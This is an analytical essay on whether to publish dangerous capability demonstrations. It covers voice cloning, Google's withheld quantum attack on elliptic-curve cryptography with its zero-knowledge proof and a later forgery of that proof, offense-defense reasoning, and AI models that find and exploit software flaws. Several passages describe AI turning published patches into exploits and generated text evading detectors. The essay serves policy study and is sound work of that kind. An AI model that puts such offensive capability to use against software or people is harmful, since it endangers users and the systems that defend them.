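# Publishing capability demonstrations that claim no beneficial use

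## What a demonstration with no stated benefit is

In a capability demonstration, researchers show that something can be done by doing it, and that is the main result. Most demonstrations raise no question about publication. The question arises when the capability could hurt people, and it gets harder when the researchers name no good use to weigh against the harm. Such cases have occurred in voice cloning, code-breaking, computer security and the biology of dangerous microbes.

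In June 2024 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E 2, a system that reads text aloud in a particular person's voice, given a sample of a few seconds. Twenty native English speakers compared its output with real recordings, and the researchers report in *VALL-E 2* (2024) that the best version was rated slightly more natural. In the ethics statement on the project's web page, *VALL-E Family*, Microsoft calls the system "purely a research project" and says it has no current plans to build the system into a product or open it to the public. The next sentence lists uses: education, entertainment, journalism, accessibility features, translation, chatbots "and so on". The statement then lists two risks, fooling voice-identification systems and impersonating people.

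The other case came from Google in March 2026. A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin wallets, web traffic and electronic passports. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported that an attack taking minutes would need fewer than half a million physical qubits (the basic units of such a machine), nearly twenty times fewer than earlier estimates. The team withheld the attack and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that let readers check that the team had quantum circuits of the stated size without revealing anything else about them.

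Neither team released a working artifact. The two cases otherwise have little in common, and the vocabulary below is meant to describe their differences.

### Claim, method, artifact

A successful demonstration proves that something is possible. The least a researcher can release is the claim, which states that the thing works. There is usually also a method, which explains how it works, and an artifact, which is the usable thing itself, such as computer code, a trained model, a genetic sequence or a break-in program.

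Whether a demonstration should have been published is a separate question for its claim, its method and its artifact. Someone who has only the claim knows that it is worth starting to look for a method. A skilled team that has the method can rebuild the artifact with some time and money. Someone who has the artifact itself needs much less skill, time and money to use it, and may need none if it is a finished product.

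VALL-E 2 and the elliptic-curve attack differ in these respects. The *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a third case, a voice-cloning system that its developers release "for academic research purposes". The wording is much like Microsoft's, but the developers also make the trained model public.

| | Claim | Method | Artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VALL-E 2* | Public, with audio samples | Public, down to the sampling algorithm and the training corpus | Kept by Microsoft |
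| *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* | Public | Public | Public |
| Babbush and colleagues | Public, with a proof | Kept back | Kept back |

The word "research" in an ethics note therefore does not show what has been released. The lack of a released artifact is not a reliable sign of caution either. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that few AI labs always publish a runnable system, or even enough detail for a straightforward replication, and that the reasons are often practical or commercial. Microsoft mentions the risks of VALL-E 2 and says it has no plans to release it, but does not give the risks as the reason.

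The boundaries between the layers are not sharp. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use a finer scale that runs from basic results through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks to easy-to-use tools. They note that a paper without code is harder for unskilled people to apply, but that it often leads to further work that makes the method easier to use. Other people can therefore turn a published method into an artifact.

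Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, draw much the same division in terms of hazards. A product hazard is software that people can directly use to cause harm, and it matters most for attackers with little skill or motivation. A data hazard is detailed information, such as blueprints, training data or models, that helps people who have some technical ability but no top researchers. An attention hazard comes from merely pointing out an idea, for instance that a cloned voice would be useful in a phone scam. These categories roughly match artifact, method and claim, though a trained model counts as data on their list and as an artifact here. More usefully, they observe that the remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet limits an attention hazard, but phone companies may need to see some public attention to voice cloning before they spend money on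 stopping it.

Separating the layers also makes it possible to publish the evidence for a result without the means of repeating it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a four-level ladder of disclosure based on this separation. It relies on a comparison with drug companies, which publish trial protocols and data on side effects but not how they synthesise the drug. The oldest tool for this is redaction, which means publishing a result without the details needed to repeat it. Another is the hash commitment, a published fingerprint of a secret document that can later be used to prove that the document existed at the time and has not changed since.

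Whittlestone and Ovadya include timing and audience in the release decision, along with what is released. In a staged release, a developer releases a system in steps, by size, user group or function, with a check between steps. With restricted access, the developer lets chosen users operate a system without handing it over to them.

### How a benefit can be missing

A stated beneficial use is a good application that the researchers name. It may differ from the work's actual benefit, because researchers sometimes name uses that never happen or fail to foresee uses that do. The phrase "no stated benefit" covers four different situations.

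In the plainest case, the researchers name no use at all. This is common in ordinary machine-learning papers. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), such papers mostly appeal to the needs of the research community, rarely mention benefits to society, and connect those benefits only loosely to the work when they do. Controversial papers rarely leave out a use, probably because researchers who expect objections name one. The ethics statement in the *VoxMel TTS Technical Report* (2026), on another voice-cloning system, comes close. It lists the risks of impersonation, synthesis without consent and attacks on speaker verification, but no uses. The developers may have left uses out only because everybody knows what speech synthesis is for.

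Some work aims only to see whether something can be done. *A Lightweight Pipeline for Noisy Speech Voice Cloning and Accurate Lip Sync* (2025) imitates a familiar person's speech and lip movements, and presents the result as "a proof-of-concept rather than a fit-for-purpose solution". The paper notes that the system has no watermark and no means of telling its output from real footage. A whole profession can encourage this kind of curiosity. Babbush and colleagues write that in their own field, quantum computing, improving code-breaking algorithms is prestigious, while discussing what those algorithms would do to the world is often taboo. They describe a "culture of detachment".

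Babbush and Neven's own paper, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026), belongs under a third heading, where the only benefit is a warning benefit, meaning the good a demonstration does only by alerting people to a danger. They give raising awareness as the purpose. People may gain from knowing that someone will be able to forge a Bitcoin transaction, if that gets them to change their cryptography in time, but nobody gains from the ability itself. Many of the well-known disputed cases are of this type. Researchers at the University of Washington designed Grover, a language model, expressly to write fake news, on the theory that imitating a malicious user would help in building defences. In 2022 a drug-discovery company published a report, written entirely as a warning, that its software could propose toxic molecules as well as medicines.

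A warning is a real benefit, but it is not counted here as a beneficial use because it works differently. A system that restores someone's voice does good each time a patient speaks through it, whatever anyone else knows about it. A warning does good only if it reaches people who did not already know about the danger and can do something about it. Most of its benefit also comes from the claim that the danger exists, whereas a use generally requires the artifact.

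The remaining case is a paper that lists uses out of habit, with none planned. VALL-E 2 is the obvious example, and such lists are common in voice-cloning papers. The ethics statement in *M5-TTS* (2026) starts with accessibility, language learning and personalised interfaces, then turns to impersonation, fraud and harassment. One source of the habit is NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, which has authors fill in a checklist on whether they discuss both positive and negative effects on society. Authors who answer that there are none have to explain why. NeurIPS acknowledges in the same guidelines that many papers will be foundational research with no particular application in mind. The answers can be perfunctory. In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares statistical models, the justification for this checklist item is a one-line description of the paper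 that mentions no effect on society, good or bad.

Papers on generative audio used to name benefits far more often than harms. Barnett (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Generative Audio Models*, read 171 papers on systems that generate music or speech, dating from February 2018 to January 2023. She did not count a system's direct purpose as a benefit, only some effect on society beyond it. She found that 112 papers (65%) named at least one positive effect and 16 (9%) named a negative one, mostly in one to three sentences. About a third named no wider benefit. Two of the 16 research teams that named a negative effect said they were holding back their model or code because of possible misuse. Barnett did the coding alone, so the exact percentages depend on one person's reading, but no plausible recount would close a gap that large. Newer voice-cloning statements routinely name risks,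 so at least the habit of leaving out harms has changed.

It is hard to tell from a paper's text whether its list of uses reflects habit or sincere intention. Liu's *VALL-E 2*, an article for Microsoft's Asian research lab, mentions generating speech for people with aphasia, who have lost language through brain damage, or with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that takes away the ability to speak. Those patients would benefit from a good voice cloner, but Microsoft did not release the one it built. It published only the claim and the method, which have no stated use except to other researchers, some of whom might build a voice cloner for patients while others build one for something else. Anyone weighing a stated benefit against a risk has to check that both come from the same layer, whether that is the claim, the method or the artifact.

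### Harm and repair

Dual use is the standard term for things that can serve both good and harmful ends. It originally contrasted civilian with military use, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) applies it to AI in both senses. The label fits so many things that it is of little help in judging a particular result. It is more informative to ask who would use the result and what they would do with it. Attackers would use it to cause harm, and defenders would protect against that harm. For a voice cloner, the attacker might be a swindler who phones someone's parents using that person's voice, and the defender might be a bank that had been identifying customers by voice.

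In software, a vulnerability is a flaw in a program, an exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is a change that repairs it. In the terms used above, announcing that a vulnerability exists is a claim, and the exploit is an artifact. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that programmers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out through automatic updates. No such update can change how people recognise a relative on the telephone.

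Model weights are the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer has no practical way to get them back. Ovadya and Whittlestone call the general pattern an access ratchet, because people can widen access to a technology but can rarely narrow it again. This is why weights are the part of a release that AI developers hesitate over longest.

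The broadest term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition covers only true information, but false alarms can also do damage. Babbush and colleagues worry that an unfounded estimate of how soon quantum computers will break Bitcoin could itself amount to an attack on the currency, which depends on public confidence. That is a large part of why they provided a proof instead of asking readers to take their word.

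How much a publication adds to any of these dangers depends on counterfactual possession, the chance that someone would have had the knowledge anyway. Gidney (2026) reports in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the elliptic-curve circuits stayed secret for about two months before a researcher in France published similar ones.

### Where the precedents are

Most cases come from computer security, biology and machine learning, probably because results in these fields are easy to share. An exploit, a genetic sequence or a set of model weights can be stored in a file, so publishing it comes close to giving readers the capability. Someone who reads a paper on a new alloy or jet engine still needs a factory to make it.

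Security researchers have the most settled habits. Most use coordinated disclosure, telling the maker of flawed software first and the public after a set time or a repair. An international standard covers the practice, and some organisations exist to pass the warnings along. Biologists have long had safety levels for laboratories, with separate procedures for each class of microbe, and they have argued for decades over which results should be published. Ovadya and Whittlestone recommend borrowing from both fields, but warn that a written norm may not be widely followed or helpful on balance. In cryptography, Babbush and colleagues took their approach from software disclosure and admit that the fit is poor, because replacing the cryptography of a whole currency takes far longer than patching a program.

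Machine learning researchers faced this question late, having traditionally shared nearly everything. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for the security practice. Critics also borrowed from security, arguing that attackers would soon have such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. Shevlane and Dafoe object that both sides had adopted the security field's conclusions along with its vocabulary. Publishing a software flaw tends to favour defenders because someone can usually fix it, but the same may not be true of the misuse a text generator makes possible.

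## How publication helps attackers and defenders

Publishing a dangerous result often helps both attackers and defenders. It improves security if it helps defenders more. Lawyers and political scientists studied this tradeoff before AI researchers did, mostly in relation to computer networks and terrorism.

Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, asked why military strategists value secrecy while many programmers insist that there is "no security through obscurity". The paper's main example is a pit covered with leaves on the path to a house. The first trespasser may fall in, but anyone who has seen or heard about the pit walks around it, so secrecy works best against a first attack. Attackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program many times and share what they learn, so hidden defences in software soon become known.

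In a 2004 article, Swire classified disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* describes the four resulting cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain | Open-source software |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military secrets | Information sharing |

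Open-source software is a clear case for disclosure only if disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of defences and spreads good defences to other users. Swire argued that at least one of these conditions often fails. When Swire announced the article on a security mailing list, Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected that it treated computer security and physical security as basically alike, asking, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" People notice when a chair is missing, but they often don't notice a computer break-in, and a defender who misses an attack learns nothing from it.

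Shevlane and Dafoe go further than the grid by listing the factors that affect how much publication helps attackers and defenders, so that someone could estimate those factors for a particular publication.

### What attackers gain

To judge counterfactual possession, Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers could discover the knowledge themselves, whether they share knowledge with each other, and whether another researcher would publish it. They think authors should disregard the last of these, for reasons discussed below. They also warn against judging by the strongest attacker. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ people who could build a text generator unaided, but many other attackers have no such staff. Far more people can rebuild a system from a paper than would have had the idea themselves.

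Attackers must also be able to use the result, which depends on whether they read and understand research and on how much else they need. A finished exploit may be enough by itself, while other results require money, equipment and further knowledge. Attackers can sometimes use knowledge intended for defenders, for example by studying a detector to learn how to avoid it. AI makes this easier. An October 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page found that GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users.

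Shevlane and Dafoe say that the people who gain most from a publication are in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, skilled enough to apply the result but not to find it themselves. The zone is wider when the result is harder to discover or easier to apply. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made a discovery, almost every attacker able to apply it gains from reading about it. If the publication includes exploit code that takes almost no skill to run, the zone includes novices.

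The parts of a single release help different people. A new insight matters most to strong teams that were close to finding it themselves. Code matters more to weaker teams, and trained weights matter most to people who can't afford the training. Publishing the method but withholding the code and weights therefore hinders novices somewhat but does very little to stop a well-funded group.

Cheap AI models probably move the whole zone downwards, because they help people both find and apply results. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held software flaws each year. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of ten inexpensive models on real flaws that AI systems had found earlier, suggests that this figure may be out of date. Over repeated runs the models found most of the flaws again,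 though no single run found most of them. The testers gave the models the files that contained the flaws, which removed much of the work, so the result is an upper bound on what the same models would find starting from a whole program.

### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, learn little from a publication about a danger they already know, but it can still push them to act. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that sounding the alarm is redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse a technology, and valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses. Their point about redundancy is too strong. *Is this Paper Dangerous?* (Shapiro and Siegel, 2010), a study of when governments should share information that terrorists could use, includes the case of security at American nuclear power plants. The regulator left certain weapons out of the attack that plants must be able to repel, although they were a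 threat according to intelligence assessments, because the industry thought the defences too expensive. Public reports by congressional auditors on weak security later helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. A company that knows about a danger may still do nothing until the public knows as well, since it would bear only part of the losses from an attack.

Publication can also bring in more people to work on a solution. The United States screens visitors' fingerprints at the border, and outside researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that people with poor-quality prints could get past the screening. They proposed scanning more of these people's fingers, which improves the screening even against someone who knows how it works. The programme's managers had never considered the problem, so they would not have known which experts to ask in confidence.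 Shapiro and Siegel conclude that sharing information with only a few selected people works well when the government already knows the weakness and whom it affects, but poorly when nobody has found the weakness yet.

Shapiro and Siegel treat this second situation as a race in which the government and terrorists search for the same weaknesses, and published information speeds up both. If the government and the society around it find and repair weaknesses much faster than terrorists find them, terrorists gain nothing from a long search and do best to attack early, usually settling for a poorer target. If terrorists are much better at searching, releasing any general information makes things worse. Shapiro and Siegel think this is highly unlikely because small underground groups have almost no capacity for research. That is a reasonable assumption about terrorists in 2010, but it is harder to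 defend for software, where some attackers are as skilled as the people they attack.

However many people work on a problem, they can fix it only if a solution exists and can spread. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a small change would remove the weakness or the weakness is built into the system, whether defenders can detect the attack, and whether the attack would overwhelm any defence. Spreading a solution is easy when one party can impose it, as when the owner of a website changes its code. It is much harder when millions of people have to act, especially if they must replace their locks or change how they deal with one another. Some defenders also face constraints that attackers do not. In critical industries, for example, the lack of standard quality checks for AI tools slows their adoption (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

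### Counting successful attacks

The factors are easier to weigh against each other as a product:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

Publication helps attackers mostly by increasing the number of attacks they attempt, and it helps defenders mostly by lowering the share of attempts that succeed. The numbers below are illustrations, not measurements.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successful attacks |
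|---|---|---|---|
| Patchable bug, unpublished | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Patchable bug, published | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Forged voice, unpublished | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Forged voice, published | 400 | 40% | 160 |

Publication raises the number of attempts from 100 to 400 in both cases. For the bug, successes fall from 50 to 20 because most users install the repair. For the voice, they rise from 50 to 160 because a warning makes people only a little harder to fool. If the loss per success stays the same, total losses are unchanged when 400 × *s* = 100 × 50%, which gives a success rate *s* of 12.5%. In general, if publication multiplies attempts by *k*, it reduces total losses only if the success rate falls below 1/*k* of what it was.

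This condition is hard to meet even for software. If updated computers are immune and the others remain as vulnerable as before, the success rate drops below 12.5% only after three-quarters of computers have the update, and the 5% in the table requires nine in ten. According to Lbath and colleagues, a patch for software on companies' own machines can take more than six months to reach 90% of them. The bug in the table may therefore do more harm published than unpublished until enough computers are patched.

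The right comparison is with what would have happened without the publication, which can differ a good deal from what was happening before it. Suppose successful voice frauds rise from 50 to 160 after a publication, but attempts would have risen to 300 anyway because other cloning tools were coming, and 150 of those would have succeeded. The publication then adds 10 successes, not 110. Whether attackers would have had the capability anyway can matter more than every other factor in the estimate.

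There is evidence that disclosure increases attack attempts. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a limited way, and found that full disclosure led to earlier and more widespread attacks. Other researchers have found that attacks on a flaw rise by several orders of magnitude after disclosure. If attempts rose a hundredfold and the loss per successful attack stayed constant, a 50% success rate would have to fall to 0.5% to keep total losses from rising, and almost no disclosure would meet that condition. But the loss per success would probably fall, because someone with a secret exploit is likely to save it for valuable targets, while those who learn of it through disclosure attack whatever they can reach.

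The product also covers only one target at a time. Shapiro and Siegel point out that attackers may respond to a better-defended site by moving to their second choice, which society may value more. And the product covers only misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe explicitly leave out every benefit other than security, including economic growth, scientific progress, and public oversight of science. They offer the framework as one input to a decision, and accept that a publication could make misuse worse and still be worth it. A demonstration with no stated use is likely to have fewer of these benefits, though it could still contribute to science.

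### Software as a special case

Disclosing software flaws looks good under this framework because nearly every factor favours it. Flaws are quick and cheap to repair. They are also in constant supply and easier to find than scientific discoveries, so attackers may well find any given one themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe give examples of fields where these conditions do not hold to show that the conclusion need not carry over to AI.

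Some viruses, most famously HIV, are very hard to vaccinate against, so research on how to make a dangerous pathogen may do little for defenders. It could help them more if the disease has a treatment or could soon have one. Drones can disrupt airports and attack oil facilities from almost any direction, and at the time of writing no cheap defence works. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher thought that only giving up master keys would completely solve the problem, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called the publication irresponsible, but publishing such a thing was normal in computer security, the researcher's field. Publication favours attackers even more in the case of nuclear weapons, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a bunker.

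Shevlane and Dafoe consider much of AI closer to these cases than to software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit the ways they deal with each other. Their example is a fraud in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and which nobody would want to remove. Warning everyone to be suspicious may also make people stop believing things that are true. Detection is difficult too. In tests of the fake-news generator Grover, articles that had got past its detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless the detector could train on many of them. Screening telephone calls for synthetic voices would mean monitoring ordinary conversations and sometimes flagging them by mistake.

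They tentatively conclude that publication worsens misuse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. The argument about social weaknesses is convincing for voices and text, but it applies less well to AI as a whole, since some dangerous AI systems attack software, whose weaknesses can be patched.

Later work has mostly extended the framework without measuring it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) applies it to releasing the weights of large AI models. The paper accepts the tentative view that openness will favour attackers more as models become more capable, and warns that too many factors are involved to predict outcomes reliably. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a longer taxonomy of factors, but says researchers still need to develop measurable indicators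 for them. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) doubts that it is useful to ask which side the balance favours, because the aim is to push it towards defence in either case. This is a fair criticism of attempts to score a whole technology, but it applies less to an author choosing between two versions of a paper, who needs to know only which version is better for defenders.

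### Whether someone else will publish it

Shevlane and Dafoe think that a common defense of risky publication, that another group would soon publish the same thing, should carry no weight. They think authors should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". For example, if ten teams have the same result, each can truthfully say that its own paper adds almost nothing, given the other nine. If all ten reason this way, attackers get ten papers with the result and no team considers itself responsible.

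One objection to withholding is that a single team can't set the field's rule. If nine other teams could publish the same result, and each independently has an 80% chance of staying silent, the chance that all nine do is 0.8⁹, or about 13%. A tenth team that stays silent therefore probably achieves nothing, and it loses the credit and whatever warning its paper would have given. This happened to some extent with GPT-2. While OpenAI was withholding the larger versions, two master's students at Brown University published a replica, partly to show that withholding was futile.

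The same arithmetic supports having a rule. If each of the nine teams has a 99% chance of staying silent, the chance that all of them do is about 91%. Silence helps a great deal when nearly everyone follows the norm and very little otherwise, so conferences, funders and groups of large laboratories are right to ask what the whole field should do. That question suits a single author less well, because the author has to take as given the likelihood that someone else will publish within months, just like the likelihood that attackers will find the result themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe do count.

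Other researchers, unlike attackers, can presumably be persuaded to follow a norm. But some rivals are beyond the reach of any norm the author could influence, and it makes sense to treat them as independent discoverers. The estimate of how soon someone else would find the same result should be in months. Google's elliptic-curve circuits stayed secret for only about two months, but even that delay helps if defenders use the time. Authors have an incentive to believe that a rival is close behind, so someone else should check the estimate.

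### Flaws found by AI

The best data on these questions come from AI systems that search for software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of large American organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits flaws much better than its predecessors. Attackers had no access to the model, but they could read the resulting disclosures. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude, and found that the firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms.

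The extra disclosures do not seem to have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the firms' published flaws within a month. Afterward, that share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, and the number of flaws exploited within three months stayed at about 6.5 a month. Public exploit code, however, grew by about two-thirds relative to other large firms outside China, roughly in step with disclosures.

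Mosk takes this to mean that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organisations with lagging defences, likewise starts from the finding that there are more flaws than attackers can exploit. If that is right, publishing one more flaw may mainly draw attackers away from others, and adding up the attempts that follow each paper exaggerates the harm. The evidence is thin, though. Exploitation is so rare that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. The number of flaws that attackers were already using when they were disclosed did not drop, so there is no proof yet that defenders are finding flaws before attackers do. The results cover about half a year in which attackers had nothing comparable to Mythos.

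Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 public vulnerability records and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026 and that a growing share were serious. The time from report to repair and the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider one publication at a time, so their analysis leaves out the shortage of people to repair findings when many arrive at once. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expect this shortage to be worst in open-source software, where AI increases the number of reports but not the number of maintainers. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models repair as a queue. Once usable findings arrive faster than an organisation can deal with them, finding more is no longer enough to make it safer.

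Mosk found no such slowdown among the firms with access, which repaired flaws reported to them about as fast as before. But this finding covers only flaws the firms had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic reported that its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed, while Mosk's estimates imply only about 470 extra disclosures a month. Any bottleneck is probably in that backlog. The owners of the affected software cannot assume that nobody else knows about these flaws, because much cheaper models can now rediscover many such flaws.

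## What the bare fact that something works gives away

A research team that announces a result but withholds the method and the artifact still reveals that the result is possible. This doesn't help people who lack the skill to achieve it, but the claim alone may be enough to get people started if they had the skill and expected the work to fail.

### Deciding whether to search

Suppose a rival team could search for a method at a cost of 10, and having the method would be worth 50. The team thinks there is a 10% chance that a workable method exists, and it would find the method if there were one. The search is worth 5 on average, which is less than it costs, so the team works on something else. Then someone proves that they have such a method. The chance rises to 100%, the search is worth 50, and the team starts searching, although it has learned nothing about how the method works.

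The team breaks even at odds of 20%, where the odds times the method's value of 50 equal the search's cost of 10. In general, the break-even odds are the cost of the search divided by the value of the method. A rival who already thought the odds were better than 20% was searching anyway, and a rival for whom the method is worth less than 10 has no reason to search even if success is certain. The claim therefore changes only what rivals do if they value the method at more than 10 but had thought the odds were too low to justify a search.

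The example assumes that a search always succeeds if there is something to find. If it succeeds only half the time, the break-even odds double to 40%, but after a proof the search is still worth 25 and costs 10. If it succeeds one time in ten, the search is worth at most 5, so the rival would not search even after a proof. An announcement is therefore less likely to lead a rival to a method that is hard to find.

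Rivals also need less evidence than defenders before they act. A 30% chance that an unsupported announcement is true is enough for a rival team to start searching for the method, whereas a company that has to replace all its cryptography may want much stronger evidence before it spends the money. When a reputable team is going to announce a result anyway, adding a proof probably helps defenders more than rivals.

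If a paper reports a capability but withholds the method, other scientists still have a reason to look for it. Whoever publishes the method first gets much of the credit, whereas a scientist gets little credit for rediscovering a published method. Everyone also knows from the paper that a method exists.

### Ideas, data and attention

Bostrom's *Information Hazards* separates hazards by the kind of information that causes them. A data hazard comes from specific details, and Ovadya and Whittlestone use the term the same way. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details, because a well-prepared person may be able to work them out. Bostrom counts the mere demonstration that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, as an idea hazard. An attention hazard comes from pointing out information that is already available, among all the other things an attacker might have considered.

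Data hazards reduce the work of the search, idea hazards can raise its odds of success, and attention hazards prompt people to consider it at all. Ovadya and Whittlestone's "attention hazard" covers both Bostrom's idea hazards and his attention hazards, but the two call for different precautions. A team can contain an idea hazard by saying nothing. If the method is already in the literature, announcing the result is an attention hazard, and withholding the artifact afterwards achieves little.

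The bare news that something works can help people with the right training figure out how, as happened with the atomic bomb. When the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, ten German nuclear scientists were interned at Farm Hall, an English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded their conversations. Werner Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news, and that evening he greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb needs. About a week later, he gave the others a lecture with a much better account of how the bomb worked. The group had only radio and newspaper reports and their own years of work on fission.

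On 12 August 1945 the US government published an official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. Smyth described the physics and the organisation of the bomb project but left out most of the engineering, including implosion, the technique that set off the plutonium bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted an official account partly so that its scientists would know what they were free to discuss. Readers could learn from it that the Americans had obtained bomb material both by enriching uranium and by making plutonium in reactors, and that more than one way of enriching uranium had worked on an industrial scale. No explosion could have shown them this. A country starting its own project would now know that these routes could work.

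It is hard to say how much this helped the Soviet Union, whose spies had already passed on far more than Smyth published. Soviet physicists knew before Hiroshima that a bomb was feasible, but the people who controlled the budget were apparently harder to persuade. Two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the NKVD, the Soviet interior ministry, in charge of a much larger effort. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949. Espionage supplied much of the method, while knowing that a bomb had worked seems to have raised the state's estimate of the odds of success.

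### What Google's proof certified

When Google published its elliptic-curve result in March 2026, it tried to give defenders a claim strong enough to act on while keeping the method from attackers. Gidney, the team member who found the main improvement, had planned to publish it in full, as with similar earlier work. This time people objected that some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their cryptography before quantum computers could break it, and that the details could then help attackers more than defenders. Gidney put the chance of such computers existing within years at between 10% and 50%. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise, and Gidney, who had always wanted to publish one, agreed readily.

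Babbush and colleagues argue that the resources an attack requires must be made public, because people who overestimate them may put off changing their cryptography until it is too late. But publishing the circuits could give attackers a blueprint. Since coordinated disclosure allows longer delays for flaws that are hard to fix, they conclude that quantum researchers should stop publishing the details of improved attacks. Babbush and Neven add that Google had consulted the US government, and they urge other teams to do as Google did.

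The announced figures were at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates for one version of the attack, and at most 1,450 and 70 million for another. A logical qubit is an error-corrected unit made of hundreds of physical qubits, and Toffoli gates are the operations that largely determine how long the computation takes. The best earlier design for a fast attack needed about 200 million Toffoli gates and more than twice as many logical qubits.

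The proof does not cover this whole computation. It covers point addition, a step in the arithmetic of elliptic curves that the attack repeats 28 times and that accounts for nearly all the cost. For the version with fewer qubits, the team proved that it had a point-addition circuit with at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. Each addition also needs a table lookup costing 3 × 2¹⁶, or about 200,000, gates, so the full attack takes

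28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million gates,

and 16 more qubits for the table index, which makes 1,191. The same sum for the version with fewer gates (1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates per addition) gives 64 million gates and 1,441 qubits. Both fit within the announced limits.

To make the proof, the team wrote a program that tests a circuit and counts its parts, then ran it on the secret circuit inside software that can prove a program ran as written without revealing its input. The program published a hash commitment, which serves as a fingerprint of the circuit. It then generated 9,024 test cases from the circuit's own contents, so that the team could not pick easy ones, and checked that the circuit got them all right. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰.

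That is much weaker than a guarantee that the circuit is always right. A circuit that is wrong on one input in a thousand passes about once in 8,000 tries, and someone can get new test cases by changing an irrelevant part of the circuit, because the cases depend on it. Participants in a later public contest with the same kind of test regularly did this. But the attack can still work despite such errors. Even if each of 28 additions went wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole computation would fail at most 28% of the time, and the attacker could run it again.

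Babbush and colleagues withheld the design of the circuit, meaning how it does the arithmetic with so few qubits and gates. But they acknowledge that the form of their proof reveals their use of ordinary reversible arithmetic and of adding points in batches looked up from a table, both standard in recent work. They also state the memory requirement, about 4.5 qubits for every bit of the key, and plot the resources needed for several key sizes. A specialist could learn a good deal from those numbers about which obstacles the team must have overcome.

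### Forged in April, matched in June

About two weeks after the announcement, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits produced a proof that appeared to beat Google's. According to Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, the forged proof claimed 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million total operations (Google's limit was 17 million) and no Toffoli gates. Google's checking software accepted it. Ryan had exploited bugs in Google's test program, not improved the quantum circuits. One bug let gates run uncounted, and another allowed operations that are impossible on a quantum computer. The real circuit behind the forgery used about 6 million Toffoli gates.

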